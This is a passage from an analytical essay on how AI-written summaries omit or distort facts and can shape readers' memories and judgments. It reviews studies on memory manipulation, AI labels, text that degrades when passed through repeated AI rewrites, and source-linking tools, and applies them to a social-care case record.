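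The fairness test *HALF* compares groups, but a model could get a good inclusion score by mentioning everyone equally while keeping different facts about them. None of these tests combines an omission check, signed errors and a comparison of groups.

### Checking a summary from memory

The usual remedy for weak benchmarks is to have a person read the summary and correct it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether people can do this for an event they witnessed.

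SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized two 25-second animated clips, five times per clip. In both clips, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up again. The clips differ only in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with nothing invented.

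Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. Thirteen got a central detail wrong, and 12 added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. Seven got no central detail wrong, but at least six of those still left out the collision, and a check for false statements about the main events would not have caught that omission.

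These numbers are a poor guide to summaries of written records. The two clips are nearly identical, so the 20 summaries are effectively repeated attempts by two models at one task. The models also had to summarize a video, and if software passes a model only some of the frames, the moment of impact may be missing from what it receives. A model that summarizes Mrs Doyle's record has certainly received the sentence about her falls. Giving the same models a written account of the crash would show how much of the problem came from the use of video.

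For the second part of the study, Sim and colleagues recruited American adults online, and 328 finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. Each watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Some summaries gave the correct road sign, and the researchers had edited the others to give the wrong one.

Among participants who read the accurate summary, 83.6% correctly recalled the sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. This gap is far too large to be chance. If half of the participants read the misleading summary, 44.8% is not significantly different from 50%, although SmarterArticles calls it worse than a coin toss.

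### Did the summary overwrite the memory?

A simple model helps to show what the gap means. Suppose a share *r* of participants remember the sign and stick to it, a share *f* answer with whatever the summary gave, and the remaining share *g* guess and are right half the time. Then

$$r + f + \tfrac{g}{2} = 0.836 \quad\text{and}\quad r + \tfrac{g}{2} = 0.448$$

Subtracting gives *f* = 0.388, so under this model nearly four in ten people answered from the summary. Since the three shares add up to 1, *r* is about 0.28 and *g* about 0.33.

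Some of them may never have noticed the sign, so reading that it was a yield sign would have given them a false belief without replacing a real memory. Sim and colleagues compared only accurate and misleading summaries, so the result can't show whether the misleading summary replaced real memories or filled in missing ones. A third group whose summary didn't mention the sign could separate the two cases. Under the same assumptions, that group would score about 84% if the misleading summary had replaced real memories, and about 64% if the people who followed it had never noticed the sign.

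The difference matters little to a council, because the reviewer approves the wrong detail either way. The experiment closely resembles the position of a social worker who visits Mrs Doyle on Monday and checks the tool's summary on Tuesday without replaying the recording. It is much less like the position of an asylum official, who has the transcript and is supposed to read it. A manager who has never met Mrs Doyle can't check the summary against memory, and so has even less protection against errors than the participants had.

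The experiment also tested only errors that replaced one detail with another, although the models' most common fault was leaving things out. People who had watched a car hit somebody would probably notice if a summary omitted the collision, but they might not notice a smaller omission, like the reason an old woman gave for refusing care. Participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, but this doesn't show that a false summary would leave those memories intact. The summary didn't mention whether it was day or night, for instance, so it couldn't mislead anyone about that.

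### Labels and skeptical readers

Sim and colleagues also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, though all the texts were based on one that ChatGPT wrote. In the Russian article *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events*, Khusainov (2026) reports that among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those given the AI label recalled the sign correctly, compared with 43.4% of those given the human label. Trust in AI and frequent use of chatbots made no significant difference either.

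A three-point gap is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that labels fail to put readers on guard. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 80 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 12 points worse to 18 points better. An 18-point improvement would be well worth having, though more than a third of readers would still get the sign wrong.

In ordinary use, people may not notice the label that marks a summary as AI-written. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, where the label was in small type, about 20% of participants answered wrongly when asked whether they had seen an AI summary.

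Making readers more skeptical may not help much. Most participants in *First Impressions* already preferred the user reviews to the AI summary shown beside them, but the summary often influenced them even when they marked it as unhelpful. The paper argues that warnings may fail with such people because they don't realize the summary has already shaped their judgment. It suggests prompting them to think about how the AI has affected their decision. Shoppers have less reason to be careful than officials, but the result is still useful for reviewers because it shows that other material on the same page does not by itself protect a reader from the summary's influence.

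### What readers notice without the original

Ghafouri and Ferrara followed each of their relay experiments with a survey of about 200 people. Each person read either the original text or a version that had been through 100 relays and a final rewrite for human readers, so nobody could compare the two.

After the news article about the libraries, people who had read the original answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, and people who had read the relayed version answered 42%. The individual questions explain most of the drop:

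| Question | Correct after the relayed version |
|---|---|
| Share of residents in favor | 88% |
| Cost of the project | 78% |
| Number of new jobs | 2% |
| Councilman who voted against | 1% |

The readers could not report the number of jobs because the text they read almost certainly no longer included it, so their memories were probably fine. Scores of 1% and 2% also suggest that they didn't make up for this by guessing. The 88% suggests that this percentage survived the relays when most did not, presumably because it mattered more to the story.

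The readers had some sense that information was missing. They rated the sufficiency of the information at 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.49 for the original. The difference is small for an article that had lost about two-thirds of its details, and a reader who senses a gap still doesn't know what to look for. For example, someone who finds Mrs Doyle's summary a bit thin doesn't know that it omits Parkinson's disease.

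Confidence was harder to judge. These are average ratings for the texts about artificial sweeteners, again from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Hedged text: original, then relayed | Assertive text: original, then relayed |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78, then 4.42 | 3.42, then 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28, then 4.32 | 3.62, then 4.15 |
| Confidence level is appropriate | 3.72, then 4.74 | 3.65, then 4.41 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed text gains surface appeal as it loses substance. This seems unfair to the readers of the assertive text, because the original presented weight loss as a certainty and a more measured version deserved a better rating. The result for the hedged text is the worrying one, because readers thought its confidence more appropriate after the relays had made it more certain. But that original was also exaggerated, with a hedge in nearly every phrase. A doctor's note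 with a single "possible" would be a better test, and readers might not react at all if that word were removed.

Readers were better at noticing when balance or emotion had been lost. Agreement that the text about a controversial speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers also found the emotional posts less genuine, and the rating for the more intense of the two fell from 6.02 to 4.74. A reviewer might therefore suspect a summary that makes a frightened person sound flat, but accept one that makes a possible illness sound definite.

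All of these readers saw text that had been through 100 relays, so the effect sizes don't apply to a single summary. The results do illustrate the position of the manager who gets only the summary, but they are little evidence about a reviewer who has the record open and could look up the councilman's name in seconds.

### With the record open

*Traceable Text* (2024) tested readers who did have the source. Its 21 participants answered questions about source texts that came with summaries containing hallucinations, and they had about a 3% chance of guessing an answer correctly. The researchers told them that experts had validated all the summaries. For half of the questions, each phrase of the summary linked to the passage it came from. These links markedly improved participants' answers when the summary contained a hallucination.

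This is encouraging, although the study was small and each person answered only four questions. It also implies that having the source available was not enough. Without the links, participants could still have checked every phrase, but searching takes effort, and they had been told there was nothing to find.

Links of this kind help a reviewer check the claims in a summary, but they don't help find omissions, since an omission has no phrase to click on. Every phrase in the falls summary would link to a supporting sentence in Mrs Doyle's record, so a conscientious reviewer who followed all the links might become more confident in a misleading picture.

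Running the links the other way might fix this. The software could show the whole record, with the passages that the summary used in gray and the rest in black. For both of Mrs Doyle's summaries, the sentence about Parkinson's disease would stand out. This would work well for a record of a hundred words, but in a file that covers twenty years, nearly everything would be black, and the software would have to choose which unused passages to show first. A language model would probably make that choice, with the same prior that led to the omissions, so somebody would need to test whether it ranks the falls as highly for Mrs Doyle as for Mr Doyle.
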